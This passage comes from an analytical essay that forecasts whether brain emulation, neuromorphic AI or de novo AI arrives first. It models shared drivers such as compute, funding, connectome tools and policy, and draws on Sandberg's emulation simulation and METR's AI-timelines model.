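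### How far the analogy holds

The greatest difference is in the amount of data. American reactors had 405 recorded common-cause events between 1997 and 2020, while emulation and de novo AI will each arrive at most once. With so little data, the estimated chance of a tie depends mostly on the starting assumption. Someone who began with the nuclear starting estimate of 2% would move to 6% after seeing a tie, and would barely move after seeing none. Someone who began by treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely would end at 67% after a tie or 33% without one.

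A forecaster could try to build a record from past pairs of rival technologies, treating each pair like a pair of pumps. I doubt this would produce a reliable number. Even within the same reactors, the estimates for strainers and pumps differ severalfold, and pairs of technologies are much less alike than those parts are. Histories of technology also tend to leave out routes that never arrived, which would bias the record towards pairs that succeeded together.

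The nuclear percentages should not carry over to AI routes. The NRC usually groups parts that are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, and its 1989 procedures assume that similar parts have the same failure probabilities. In the example with hazards of 8% and 2% a year, a shock of 1% a year is an eighth of A's hazard but half of B's, so no single $\beta$ describes both. If the forecaster applied the nuclear 2% to A, the shock would be 0.16% a year and the routes would tie less than 2% of the time, but the nuclear figure was measured on pairs of near-identical machines.

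Engineers also rarely care which of two identical pumps fails first. They want to know how likely both are to be out of action, so their data measure the strength of the dependence but not the relative effects that determine which of two unlike routes arrives first. Most of their models also assume that a common cause pushes both parts the same way, whereas a budget decision might speed up one route by taking money from the other. Mohtashami-Borzadaran and colleagues adapt the common-shock model to this case by making the shared event come late for one part when it comes early for the other. With the same rates as before, B's chance of being first is 21%, compared with 11% under the ordinary shock, and exact ties no longer occur.

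Nuclear practice is still a useful guide to building a forecast. Under the 1989 procedures, engineers model the known causes explicitly and use common-cause parameters only for the dependence that remains. They normally also model separately any case where one part's failure causes another's. A forecaster can likewise first estimate how each known driver affects each route's hazard, then use a common shock only for the remaining dependence.

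## Compute, funding and neuroscience tools as shared drivers

A forecaster who wants to follow the nuclear engineers' practice first needs a list of the causes that could bring each route forward or set it back. Eth mapped the main technologies in 2017:

| Technology | De novo AI | Neuromorphic AI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Essential | Essential | Essential, probably in larger amounts |
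| AI research | Essential | Helps indirectly | Helps indirectly |
| Neuroscience | Not necessary | Essential, mainly for general principles | Essential, mainly for details |
| Nanoscale neural probes | Not necessary | Useful | Probably essential |

When Eth wrote, nobody had yet developed nanoscale neural probes, which would record electrical and chemical signals at the scale of single synapses across large parts of a living brain.

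Eth also describes indirect effects. Faster computers let AI researchers test more algorithms, and better algorithms help engineers design faster computers. Both improve the models that neuroscientists use. All these effects are positive, so the map suggests that good news for one route is usually good news for the others.

The map shows the direction of each effect but not its size. Computing hardware is the only technology that all three routes need directly, but it links their arrival dates strongly only if a shortage of it is holding back more than one route.

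### Compute

AI developers are rapidly buying more computing power. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a forecast in which the world's stock of AI chips grows from the equivalent of 18 million Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs) at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

One emulation would use very little of the GPU stock forecast for the end of 2026. Schons estimates that, with each neuron represented in the simplest possible way, running a mouse brain would take about 20 GPUs and running a human brain about 20,000, or one two-thousandth of that stock.

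These numbers largely follow from memory requirements. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of the report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), puts the memory requirement at 1 to 2 terabytes for a mouse and 1 to 3 petabytes for a human. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 20 of them hold 1.6 terabytes and 20,000 hold 1.6 petabytes.

The memo reaches a similar figure for a more detailed model that can also learn. A simulation that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would need at least 400,000 GPUs. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so almost all updates would change nothing. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, the main remaining problem is storing the state of 170 trillion synapses, which takes 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs. These are rough estimates, produced with the AI model Claude.

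The worm *C. elegans* is good evidence that computing power is not what limits emulation. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes, and fewer than a third when the worm can move freely.

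*Press & Media*, a page from MxSchons GmbH, which coordinated the 2025 report, names experimental data as the bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Optical methods can now record a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion readings a second, about 700 times the current rate, and a human brain 17.2 trillion, about 860,000 times the current rate.

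Emulation needs both enough computing and enough data, so it arrives on the later of two dates:

$$T_E=\max(C,D),$$

where $C$ is the date on which computing becomes good enough and $D$ is the date on which the data do. Delaying $C$ has no effect while it remains earlier than $D$.

For example, suppose that de novo AI arrives in 2032 if chips improve quickly and in 2042 if they improve slowly. Computing becomes good enough for emulation in 2030 or 2040 respectively. Emulation also needs data, which have a 20% chance of being ready in 2035 and are otherwise ready in 2060. Slow chips delay AI by ten years. They delay emulation by five years if the data are ready in 2035 and not at all otherwise, so the average delay is one year. The two dates are therefore only weakly correlated, and a forecaster who saw AI arrive late would learn little about when emulation will arrive.

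The link would be stronger if chips stopped improving for decades. Computing might then be the last requirement for emulation to be met, and both routes would be very late. The two routes would therefore be more likely to arrive late together than early together. Sandberg's 2014 simulation showed that this possibility can matter a great deal.

Compute would also matter more if a faithful emulation needed much more biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain ranged from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations a second. The current figure of about $10^{19}$ is near the bottom of that range. If the true figure were $10^{24}$, emulation would need 100,000 times as much compute, which could easily make compute the last requirement to be met again.

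Some kinds of hardware progress help emulation less than others. Processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they exchange data has grown 1.4-fold. Over a decade, that amounts to gains of about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold. Communication between chips was the main reason the 2024 Fudan simulation ran so slowly. AI developers face the same imbalance, but they have spent a decade writing software to spread their work efficiently over many chips, while most computational neuroscience still uses one GPU or a small cluster.

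A first emulation needs only one large cluster. But by the memo's central estimate, computing would have to become 200 times cheaper before an emulation running at natural speed cost no more per hour than a senior knowledge worker. Compute is therefore a much stronger shared driver if the forecast defines arrival by economic effects rather than by the first emulation.

### Funding and talent

Emulation is a very small field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and probably fewer than 5,000 including people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. The memo puts funding specifically for emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI research and development receives $100 billion to $200 billion, thousands of times as much.

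The budget for the neuroscience that emulation draws on is larger but harder to estimate. MxSchons GmbH puts funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year but cites no source. According to a footnote in the memo, $2 billion to $4 billion may be more reasonable, depending on what is included. Neuroscience as a whole receives about $30 billion, mostly for work on diseases.

A young AI company can raise more money than brain emulation receives in a decade. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investors gave $1 billion to a laboratory founded in late 2025, which hopes to train AI with less data and computing. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) says the laboratory has a couple of dozen staff and no product. By contrast, *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes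 a $19 million effort to give more biologists access to brain-mapping technology.

Emulation researchers could do a lot with a small fraction of AI funding. Schons estimates that a good emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, would cost about $100 million, or one thousandth of a $100 billion AI budget. The first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion, though that figure is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, and the first human one would cost tens of billions.

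A general boom in technology investment can therefore help both routes. Some investors already fund both kinds of research. Lux Capital, for example, co-led the funding round for Flapping Airplanes and also backed Flourish, which studies brains to design AI (described below). A fall in the value of AI companies could leave such investors with less money for either.

Funding for neuroscience does not necessarily help emulation. *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (Dina, 2026) describes Hemispheric, a company whose AI model reads brain activity from outside the head. Non-invasive methods cannot distinguish single neurons, so Zanichelli and colleagues give them little space in their report on emulation. Hemispheric's $52 million is probably more than emulation research receives in a year, but it may do almost nothing to advance that research.

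Competition for staff works against emulation, because brain mapping depends on machine-learning specialists, whom AI companies also want. If AI companies hired 50 of the 500 people who work directly on emulation, the field would lose a tenth of its staff, while the AI industry's workforce would barely grow. It is unclear how many specialists leave, so an AI boom could, on balance, speed up or slow down emulation.

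Whether an AI boom speeds up or slows down emulation affects which route is likely to arrive first. If a boom mainly brings new money to emulation, the two routes tend to be early together or late together. If it mainly takes staff away, some of them would return during an AI slump, and emulation would speed up in the futures where AI is late, which are the ones where emulation has a chance of coming first.

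Extra money may also produce less progress than the amount would lead one to expect. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade. MxSchons GmbH credits the work with useful tools and data, but acknowledges that several original goals were harder than expected. Researchers had far less data then, so the same money might achieve more today.

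### Tools for mapping and recording brains

The cost of a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons, has fallen faster than almost anyone expected. To make one, researchers slice a preserved brain into very thin sections, photograph them under a microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from image to image. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

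Proofreading used to account for nearly all of the cost. Schons describes a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that mapping a mouse brain with about 70 million neurons would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* summarises the same projection as about 15 years and $10 billion. Recent experience made those figures look realistic. One project described by E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit that develops mapping tools, traced only about 1,500 mouse neurons but needed more than a million manual corrections.

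Schons now considers $100 million and about five years plausible for the whole mouse brain, because of three advances:

- Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to about 20 times its normal size with a water-absorbing gel. Researchers can then trace neurons with ordinary light microscopes and label particular proteins, which electron microscopes show poorly.
- Protein barcodes give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins. Software can recognise two pieces of the same neuron even if the tissue between them is missing.
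- PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, proposes ways to join fragments of neurons and rejects those that produce implausible shapes. Its developers reported an 84-fold increase in the speed of proofreading.

If the 84-fold gain applied to the whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost $83 million to $250 million instead of $7 billion to $21 billion. Adding the Wellcome Trust's estimate for imaging gives a total of about $280 million to $550 million. PATHFINDER therefore accounts for most of the fall in cost, but reaching $100 million also requires cheaper imaging and even less proofreading. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates low hundreds of millions of dollars for the first mouse connectome and tens of millions for each one after it, which seems the safer estimate.

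The other two advances could provide the rest of the saving, but neither has yet worked on an entire mouse brain at the necessary resolution. E11 Bio (2024) expected its combination of barcodes, expansion microscopy and AI to make whole-brain mapping at least 100 times cheaper. But the barcodes must reach almost every neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that one of the better viruses for delivering genes through the blood reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells.

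Mapping a human brain would still be very expensive. MxSchons GmbH's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $86 billion. Schons's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a complete human emulation must therefore assume that costs keep falling well after 2030.

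The largest complete connectome so far is of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced it in September 2026, after a decade of work. Januszewski and Jain have since improved PATHFINDER by training it partly on artificial neurons, but they say that mapping a fly still takes years of human checking and that modelling a human brain "remains out of reach".

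AI research has helped here, as Eth's map predicts. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on corrections that people had already made to the male fly's wiring map. It estimates that the model could deliver 90% of the value of one kind of proofreading at 80% less cost. The model also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years. Better AI methods thus advance de novo AI directly and emulation through its tools, which makes them a shared driver even before human-level AI exists.

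Rapid AI progress doesn't speed up emulation to the same degree, because tissue would still have to be sliced, stained and imaged even if proofreading cost nothing. Schons expects AI to greatly accelerate some stages but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that must happen in order, since chemistry limits the speed of many of them.

Whether a connectome is enough for emulation is also disputed. A map made after death shows how neurons connect but not how they behave, and Eth doubts that anyone can learn the missing details without probes that work inside living brains. If Eth is right, emulation will need another technology even if connectomes become cheap. Carboncopies, a foundation that maintains a roadmap to emulation, likewise contrasts extraordinary advances in mapping structure with the continuing difficulty of recording activity.

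Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording and mapping the same small animals, such as young zebrafish, to learn how a neuron's structure and proteins predict its activity, then applying those rules to larger brains. A 2021 experiment on mouse cortex was encouraging because the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. Nobody has shown that the approach works for a whole mammalian brain, so cheaper connectomes may bring emulation forward by many years or by very few.

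The same tools can serve neuromorphic AI. Flourish raised $500 million in June 2026 at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The company wants to build AI that uses far less energy, and plans its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. Its research will include cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be basic units of information processing. Aesop Academy (2026), a less authoritative source, says the company's system uses connectomics to design AI.

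Flourish could help emulation by improving microscopes or publishing maps. It could also compete with emulation projects for equipment and specialists, since only a handful of facilities have several of the fastest electron microscopes. Cheaper mapping is likely to benefit neuromorphic AI before emulation, because Flourish can use a map of a small piece of cortex, while an emulation needs a map of the whole brain. This holds even if no ideas spread from unfinished emulation work.

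Eth nevertheless argues that better probes could make neuromorphic AI less likely to come first. Better probes might help emulation gain a few years on neuromorphic AI, and neuromorphic AI gain a few years on de novo AI. If the two brain-based routes would otherwise arrive close together, with de novo AI much further away, emulation's gain on neuromorphic AI is more likely to change the order. The argument fails if emulation is instead far behind the other two. Schons expects a human emulation in the late 2040s, while Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough in energy use within five years. Such a breakthrough would be a long way from human-level AI, but the gap between the dates does suggest that the brain-based routes are further apart than Eth assumed.

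### Policy and recessions

A moratorium on advanced AI would delay de novo AI but let brain research continue, so the arrival dates of de novo AI and emulation would be less closely linked. The memo treats a worldwide moratorium as the best case for investing in emulation, but the moratorium it describes would begin after human-level AI already exists. It gives only about a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that countries would also agree to such a halt.

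A moratorium before human-level AI would have to last a long time to change which route comes first. Even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is more than 20 years away. A moratorium with a constant 10% annual hazard of collapsing would have only a 14% chance of lasting 20 years. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the moratorium, so de novo AI could arrive soon after it collapsed.

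The effect of the rules would depend on their wording as well. A ban on training powerful AI would probably allow neuron-tracing software, but a limit of 10,000 GPUs per computing cluster would also block the human emulation that Schons describes. Neuromorphic AI would presumably fall under most bans, since it would raise many of the same concerns as de novo AI.

Chip controls have a less predictable effect. Restricting exports of advanced chips slows AI developers in the targeted countries, but forecasts usually concern the first arrival anywhere. If the leading developers are elsewhere, the restrictions may not delay that date, and could bring it forward slightly by leaving those developers more chips. Reducing the world's total supply would be more likely to delay AI. Neither policy would affect emulation much while data remain the bottleneck.

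Governments can also speed up or slow down only the brain-based routes. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health launched a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and prepare for a complete map by 2033. But The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025) warns that US policy changes and funding cuts threaten a wide range of neuroscience programmes. These cuts came during a boom in AI investment, so public funding for brain research can fall while private funding for AI rises.

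A recession would probably delay both routes, though perhaps not at the same time. Private investors can withdraw from AI within months, while research grants often run for several years and public budgets may fall only later. A short recession might hardly affect which route arrives first. A long one would slow purchases of AI chips and make it harder to raise the billions of dollars that large brain-mapping projects need, so it is one of the more plausible reasons for both routes to be late.

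### Comparing the drivers

The table gives a judgement of how a large but realistic change in each driver would affect each route's arrival time, with the confidence in that judgement in brackets. Emulation counts as having arrived when the first emulation of a human brain works, whatever it costs to run.

| Driver | De novo AI | Neuromorphic AI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | Sooner, strong (high) | Sooner, moderate (low) | Sooner, weak (medium) |
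| Better AI methods | Sooner, strong (high) | Sooner, moderate (medium) | Sooner, moderate (medium) |
| Boom in AI investment | Sooner, strong (high) | Sooner, moderate (medium) | Either direction, weak (low) |
| Cuts to public neuroscience funding | Almost no effect (medium) | Later, weak (low) | Later, moderate (medium) |
| Cheaper connectomes | Almost no effect (medium) | Sooner, moderate (low) | Sooner, moderate to strong (medium) |
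| Better recording of living brains | Almost no effect (medium) | Sooner, moderate (low) | Sooner, strong (medium) |
| Export controls on chips | Either direction, weak (low) | Either direction, weak (low) | Almost no effect (medium) |
| Moratorium on advanced AI | Later, strong while it lasts (high) | Later, strong if the rules cover it (medium) | Either direction, weak (low) |
| Long recession | Later, moderate (medium) | Later, moderate (low) | Later, moderate (low) |

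## Simulating both routes from their requirements

A judgement such as "sooner, strong" does not give an ordering probability until somebody turns it into numbers. One way to do that is a structural model, which derives each route's arrival time from the things the route needs and the causes that supply them. A computer generates many possible futures. For each one, it:

- draws a value for every driver that affects both routes, such as the price of computing;
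- draws the uncertainties that belong to one route alone;
- works out when each route meets each of its requirements, and takes the latest of those dates as the route's arrival time;
- records which route came first.

A route's ordering probability is the share of simulated futures in which it arrives first. The program must draw each shared driver, such as the price of computing, once per future and use that value for both routes. These shared draws create the dependence, so the forecaster does not have to choose a correlation. If the program drew the price separately for each route, some futures would have cheap chips for AI and expensive ones for emulation, and the result would be no better than multiplying two independent forecasts.

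### Sandberg's model of emulation

Sandberg built a model of this kind for emulation alone in 2014. Each run has six steps:

1. **Resolution.** He draws the level of biological detail that an emulation needs. The draws centre on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, with a spread of one level on his scale. Each level implies a number of operations per second.
2. **Budget.** He draws the money available for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion, so that each tenfold range is equally likely.
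3. **Computing trend.** He resamples historical data on computing power per dollar and fits an S-shaped curve to the sample, so each run has its own growth rate and ceiling. Hardware is ready when the budget buys enough computing for the resolution in step 1. If the curve levels off too low, that never happens.
4. **Scanning.** Serious research starts on a random date in the next 30 years. Learning to scan a human brain then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
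5. **Neuroscience.** Learning to turn a scan into a working model starts on the same date, but with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. **Arrival.** Emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

Sandberg ran this simulation 100,000 times. Emulation never arrived in a fifth of the runs. Among the rest, it arrived before 2040 in only 2.4%, by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. Across all runs, the chance of emulation by 2080 was 60%.

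Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These shares matter for forecasting which route comes first, because the price of computing links the arrival dates of emulation and AI mainly when hardware comes last. With an older computing data set by the economist William Nordhaus, hardware came last in only 32% of the successful runs. Using this data set would therefore weaken that link, even though it moves emulation's median date by only five years.

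The shape of the computing curve matters more. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's main objection to an early version was that its computing costs fall towards a permanent floor and get close to it by about 2040. Sandberg later tried a plain exponential with no floor. Every run then has enough computing eventually, but the median moves back 51 years, from 2064 to 2115, because the exponential follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000.

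The model is now mainly of historical interest. Its computing data come from a 2006 paper, and emulation is now held back by a lack of experimental data, which Sandberg represented with two rough guesses about how long research would take. Zanichelli and colleagues have since published 24 data sets with 2,086 data points, along with an open calculator that estimates the cost of an emulation project for a chosen animal and imaging method. A rebuilt model could use these in place of several of the guesses.

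A rebuilt model should also include some dependences that Sandberg left out, several of which he names himself. Better scanning would speed up neuroscience, and vice versa, but his model links them only through a common start date, which gives the two dates a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Cheap computing would probably go with energy-efficient computing, which he simulated separately. A society willing to spend a billion dollars on computing would presumably also pay for the microscopes that scanning needs. The required resolution should affect scanning as well as hardware, since a brain that needs simulating in finer detail also needs scanning in finer detail.

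Leaving out positive links like these makes the forecast for emulation too late. Suppose each of three requirements has a 50% chance of being met by 2060. The chance that all three are met by then is 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if they are always met together.

### Requirements that nobody listed

Leaving out a requirement makes a route seem more likely to arrive by a given date than it is. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that emulation depends on a complex network of earlier technologies and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of it. A slow technology in the rest of the network could hold up everything else. If a forecaster lists three independent requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met by some date, the estimated chance of emulation by then is 73%. If there are actually ten such requirements, the chance is 35%.

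Alstott also argues that a forecaster can find bottlenecks even with noisy forecasts. For example, suppose one technology is forecast for around 2040 and another for around 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. If the errors are independent, the second technology has a 92% chance of arriving later. A funder who wants emulation sooner can therefore support the second one with some confidence, because speeding up the first would probably not help.

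This makes a detailed list of requirements valuable even when its dates are inaccurate. It also suggests that a structural model of emulation is most likely to fail by omitting a technology its builders never thought of, because they can test the model's sensitivity only to the numbers they put in.

### A current model of AI timelines

On the AI side, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains a structural model with 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts this to eight. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its small model describes how AI takes over the work of AI research, in two equations:

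$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}\,S^{1-\beta},\qquad f=\frac{1}{1+\left(E/CS\right)^{v}} .$$

$S$ is how efficiently software uses computing power, $L$ is the amount of human research labour, $C$ is the amount of compute, and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Effective compute is the product $CS$.

The first equation gives the speed of software progress. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when AI does half of them, twice as much human labour goes into each remaining task. When AI does 99%, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much. The exponent $\alpha$ limits the benefit of this extra labour. At $\alpha=0.2$, a hundredfold increase in labour per task makes research only 2.5 times as fast. The exponent $\zeta$ similarly limits the benefit of extra compute, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further improvements become harder to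 find.

The second equation turns effective compute into automation. $E$ is the level at which AI does half the tasks, and $v$ sets how fast the share rises after that. METR takes $1/v$ to lie between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from half the tasks to 99% of them therefore requires effective compute to grow by a factor of between 1,000 and 240 million, so it is not surprising that $v$ is, with $\beta$, one of the two parameters that affect the date most. The median simulated date for 99% automation is in 2032. A forecaster comparing AI with emulation would still need a step from automated AI research to the chosen criterion for human-level AI.

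In this model, unlike in Sandberg's, one requirement can make up for another. AI reaches a given level when $CS$ is large enough, so better software can compensate for a shortage of chips, though the shortage would still cause a delay. At the growth rates assumed for 2026, 5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute, a millionfold gain in effective compute takes a little over five years. If compute grew only 1.3-fold a year and software growth stayed the same, the same gain would take a little over seven years.

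Anyone joining the two models would find that computing enters them very differently:

- METR gives compute a single path, the same in every run. A quantity that never varies cannot make two dates move together, so the path has to become random before it can link AI to emulation.
- Sandberg lets computing vary enormously. By 2100, the middle 90% of his curves for computing power per dollar spans 37 powers of ten.
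- METR's $C$ is the amount of compute, which can grow because chips get cheaper or because developers buy more of them. Sandberg's curve is about price, with the budget drawn separately.

A joint model should split compute into price and spending. In each simulated future, it would draw one path for chip prices and use it for both routes. Spending needs separate but linked budgets for AI and emulation. AI software that traces neurons may also connect the routes, but in that case progress in AI would directly affect progress in emulation.

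The AI models also leave out some drivers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the larger model's forecasts as conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. A joint simulation built on these forecasts would include no futures with a moratorium, where emulation has some of its best chances of arriving first. To give an unconditional probability of which route arrives first, the simulation would need to add a moratorium as a random event.

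### A small joint model

A forecaster can get much of the benefit from a far smaller model. Take the running example again, with median waits of 8 years for A and 40 for B, and log-standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.7. Let $D$ be a shared driver, such as the state of the computing industry, with a standard normal distribution. Positive values are unfavourable. Then

$$\ln T_A=\ln 8+0.5\,D+e_A,\qquad \ln T_B=\ln 40+0.3\,D+e_B,$$

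where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are independent and stand for everything that affects only one route. The numbers 0.5 and 0.3 are loadings, which set how strongly the driver affects each route. If the driver is one standard deviation unfavourable, A's wait is 65% longer and B's is 35% longer.

The total spread of each forecast must stay the same, so the driver takes over part of it. The variance of A's log wait is 0.64, of which the driver accounts for $0.5^2=0.25$. For B it accounts for 0.09 out of 0.49. The correlation between the two log waits is

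$$\frac{0.5\times0.3}{0.8\times0.7}=0.27,$$

and the Gaussian formula then gives B a 3.9% chance of coming first, compared with 6.5% under independence.

Now add competition for funding as a second driver, with loadings of 0.3 on A and −0.3 on B. When it is positive, money moves from A to B, so that A is slower and B is faster. It cancels part of the first driver's effect:

| Drivers in the model | Correlation of log waits | Chance that B is first |
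|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.5% |
| State of computing | 0.27 | 3.9% |
| State of computing and competition for funding | 0.11 | 5.5% |

The competition's loading on A is smaller than the first driver's and its loading on B is the same size, yet it cancels more than half of the first driver's effect. A forecaster who modelled only the drivers that help both routes would overestimate the dependence and underestimate B's chance of arriving first.

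### When news arrives

The main advantage of naming the drivers is that the forecaster can respond to news about them. With the first driver alone, learning its value changes both forecasts:

| State of computing | A's median wait | B's median wait | Chance that B is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation favourable | 4.9 years | 30 years | 2.1% |
| Not yet known | 8 years | 40 years | 3.9% |
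| One standard deviation unfavourable | 13 years | 54 years | 5.6% |

Bad news about computing delays both routes, but it raises B's chance of coming first because it delays A more. The change in B's chance depends on the difference between the two routes' loadings on computing. If the loadings were equal, news about computing would not change B's chance.

Competition for funding affects A less than the state of computing does, but its loadings on the two routes differ by three times as much. In the model with both drivers, learning that the competition is one standard deviation in B's favour raises B's chance from 5.5% to 10.5%, while learning that it is one standard deviation in A's favour lowers B's chance to 0.3%. A forecaster who can investigate only one of the two drivers should therefore investigate the competition.

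Naming the drivers also helps forecasters interpret a surprise. Suppose A arrives after only 3.6 years, one standard deviation early on the logarithmic scale. In the model with only the first driver, a forecaster who doesn't know the cause should lower B's median from 40 years to 33. If cheap computing explains the whole surprise, B's median falls to 25 years. If computing costs were as expected and the cause was specific to A, such as a new training method, B's median stays at 40. A copula with the same correlation gives 33 years in every case, because it contains no drivers.

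With a larger model, a forecaster can respond to news by discarding the simulated futures that do not fit it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026, after METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and kept only the model runs that matched that figure. In those runs, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Before the news, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

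The same filter would work on a joint model. Each remaining run would also include a date for emulation, so the forecaster could calculate the new ordering probability without further assumptions. The news in this case, about AI automating its own research, is only weak evidence about microscopes or chip prices. It should therefore make the forecast date for AI earlier by much more than the date for emulation, apart from any help that AI gives to brain research.

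Filtering is less reliable when the news is very surprising. Less than three months before this news, even the group's most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%. Filtering would therefore keep fewer than 4,000 of 100,000 runs, and those would be the runs with the most unusual parameter values. The surprise may also mean that the equations are wrong, in which case no choice of parameters is a good guide. The group looked for explanations of the model's error but could not reach strong conclusions.

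### Evidence from the costs of past technologies

The loadings in the small model are guesses. Measuring how progress in different technologies has moved together in the past would be better. Economists have good data on costs, but they have mostly used it to forecast one technology at a time.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and part of each shock carries over into the next year. To test the model, they made over 6,000 forecasts from many past dates, using only data available at each date and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as fast as the model predicts. Farmer and Lafond call the model "correlated" because shocks carry over from year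 to year within one technology. They do not estimate any correlation between technologies.

They do calculate the chance that one technology will be cheaper than another by a given date, assuming that their shocks are independent. Their example sets solar panels, whose cost falls by about 10% a year, against a rival that starts at a third of the price and does not improve. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper after 11 years. The same formula shows what independence leaves out. The table assumes that the rival's cost is as erratic as solar's:

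| Years after the start | Chance that solar is cheaper, independent shocks | Chance that solar is cheaper, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 10% |
| 20 | 71% | 78% |

Positive correlation strengthens whichever technology is the favourite at the time, for the same reason as with lognormal arrival dates.

We could estimate the correlation by comparing two technologies' shocks year by year, but many of Farmer and Lafond's series contain only 15 or 20 years. If 20 pairs of yearly shocks showed a correlation of 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.7. Pooling many pairs of technologies would narrow this range, but only by assuming that the pairs are alike.

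In *Wright meets Markowitz*, Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017) study how to divide investment between two technologies whose costs fall as people produce more of them. They generally assume that the random shocks are uncorrelated. Where they allow a correlation, as when one innovation helps both technologies, they choose its value instead of estimating it. The two technologies are still connected because total production is fixed, so producing more of one means producing less of the other. In one case, both start with a cost of 2 and equal experience. Leaving random shocks aside, each cost falls to 1.41 if they share production equally. If one gets all the production, its cost falls to 1.15 and the other's stays at 2. Competition for a fixed amount of production can therefore open a large gap between two initially identical technologies, even if their shocks are uncorrelated.

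The more recent *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* makes probabilistic cost forecasts for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen), conditional on how much of each the world builds. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) forecasts the components of solar and wind costs separately, using about 20,000 data points from more than 60 countries.

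One of those components, the percentage of the initial outlay that investors must recover each year, including a return, is a shared driver. It is very similar for solar and wind farms because it depends largely on a country's financial markets. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's cost formula, raising it from 5% to 10% increases the cost of solar electricity by 83% and that of wind by 63%. Wind rises less because wind farms have higher running costs, which the change does not affect. A forecaster can calculate the loadings here from accounting, without estimating any correlation. For emulation and AI, the closest equivalent would be to work out what share of each project's cost goes on chips.

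The breakdown also shows a bottleneck. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar falls to about $8 by 2050. Extrapolating the total cost of wind power would miss this floor.

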